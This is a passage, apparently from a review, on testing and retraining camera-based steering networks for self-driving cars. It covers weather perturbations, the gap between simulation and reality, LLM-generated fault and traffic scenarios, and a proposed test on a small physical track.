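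The newer version of PerturbationDrive, the tool that Lambertenghi and colleagues used, offers another such test. Leonhard and colleagues added rain and snow that move naturally from one frame to the next, including drops that stick to the lens and slide down it. This movement should matter more when the network is driving than when it is tested on stored images. Noise that changes in every frame may cause errors that cancel out, like those of the network that errs left and right in turn, but a drop that covers a lane marking for several seconds is more likely to cause a steady error in one direction.

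### From the simulator to a real car

Simulated pictures also differ from real ones, and some networks are more sensitive to the difference than others. Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated drives to stretches of the real Udacity recordings with similar steering angles. For Autumn and Komanda, average error on the simulated and real versions differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs. For Chauffeur this was true of only 66%, and its error was larger on the simulated images in all the remaining pairs. They suggest that Chauffeur may have overfitted to the texture of real photographs. A network retrained in a simulator could instead overfit to simulated images and make larger errors on real ones.

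Stocco and colleagues cite a figure of 60% for how well results transfer between virtual and physical tests of driving systems. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that their gains may not translate directly to the real world, where sensors wear out and have their own noise.

Recent work on generated test conditions does not always include driving tests. Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026), in *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, used a language model to describe camera faults and bad weather, and an image generator to add them to pictures from a small wheeled robot. The error of a lane-following network rose by up to 99% on the altered pictures. A developer can tell from these results which conditions to retrain for, but not how often the robot would leave its lane.

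The same paper describes a closed-loop result from another system, LLM-Attacker, which uses language models to find the vehicles in a traffic scene that could cause a dangerous encounter and give them riskier paths. Training a driving system on these scenes cut its collision rate by about half compared with training on normal scenes. That comparison includes a control, which the steering experiments lack. But it concerns reactions to other vehicles in a simulator, and steering from camera images is a different problem.

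The best evidence that retraining helps physical vehicles is still the field test of NVIDIA's small robot, in which training on rotated views stopped the robot's drift. The engineers had noticed the drift themselves rather than finding it with a test generator.

A better physical test could take only about 40 minutes of driving. Stocco and colleagues' car covers its 11 m track in about eight seconds at full speed, so a hundred laps take around 13 minutes. A team could run the original network, the retrained one and a control network for a hundred laps each, with fog added to the camera images.
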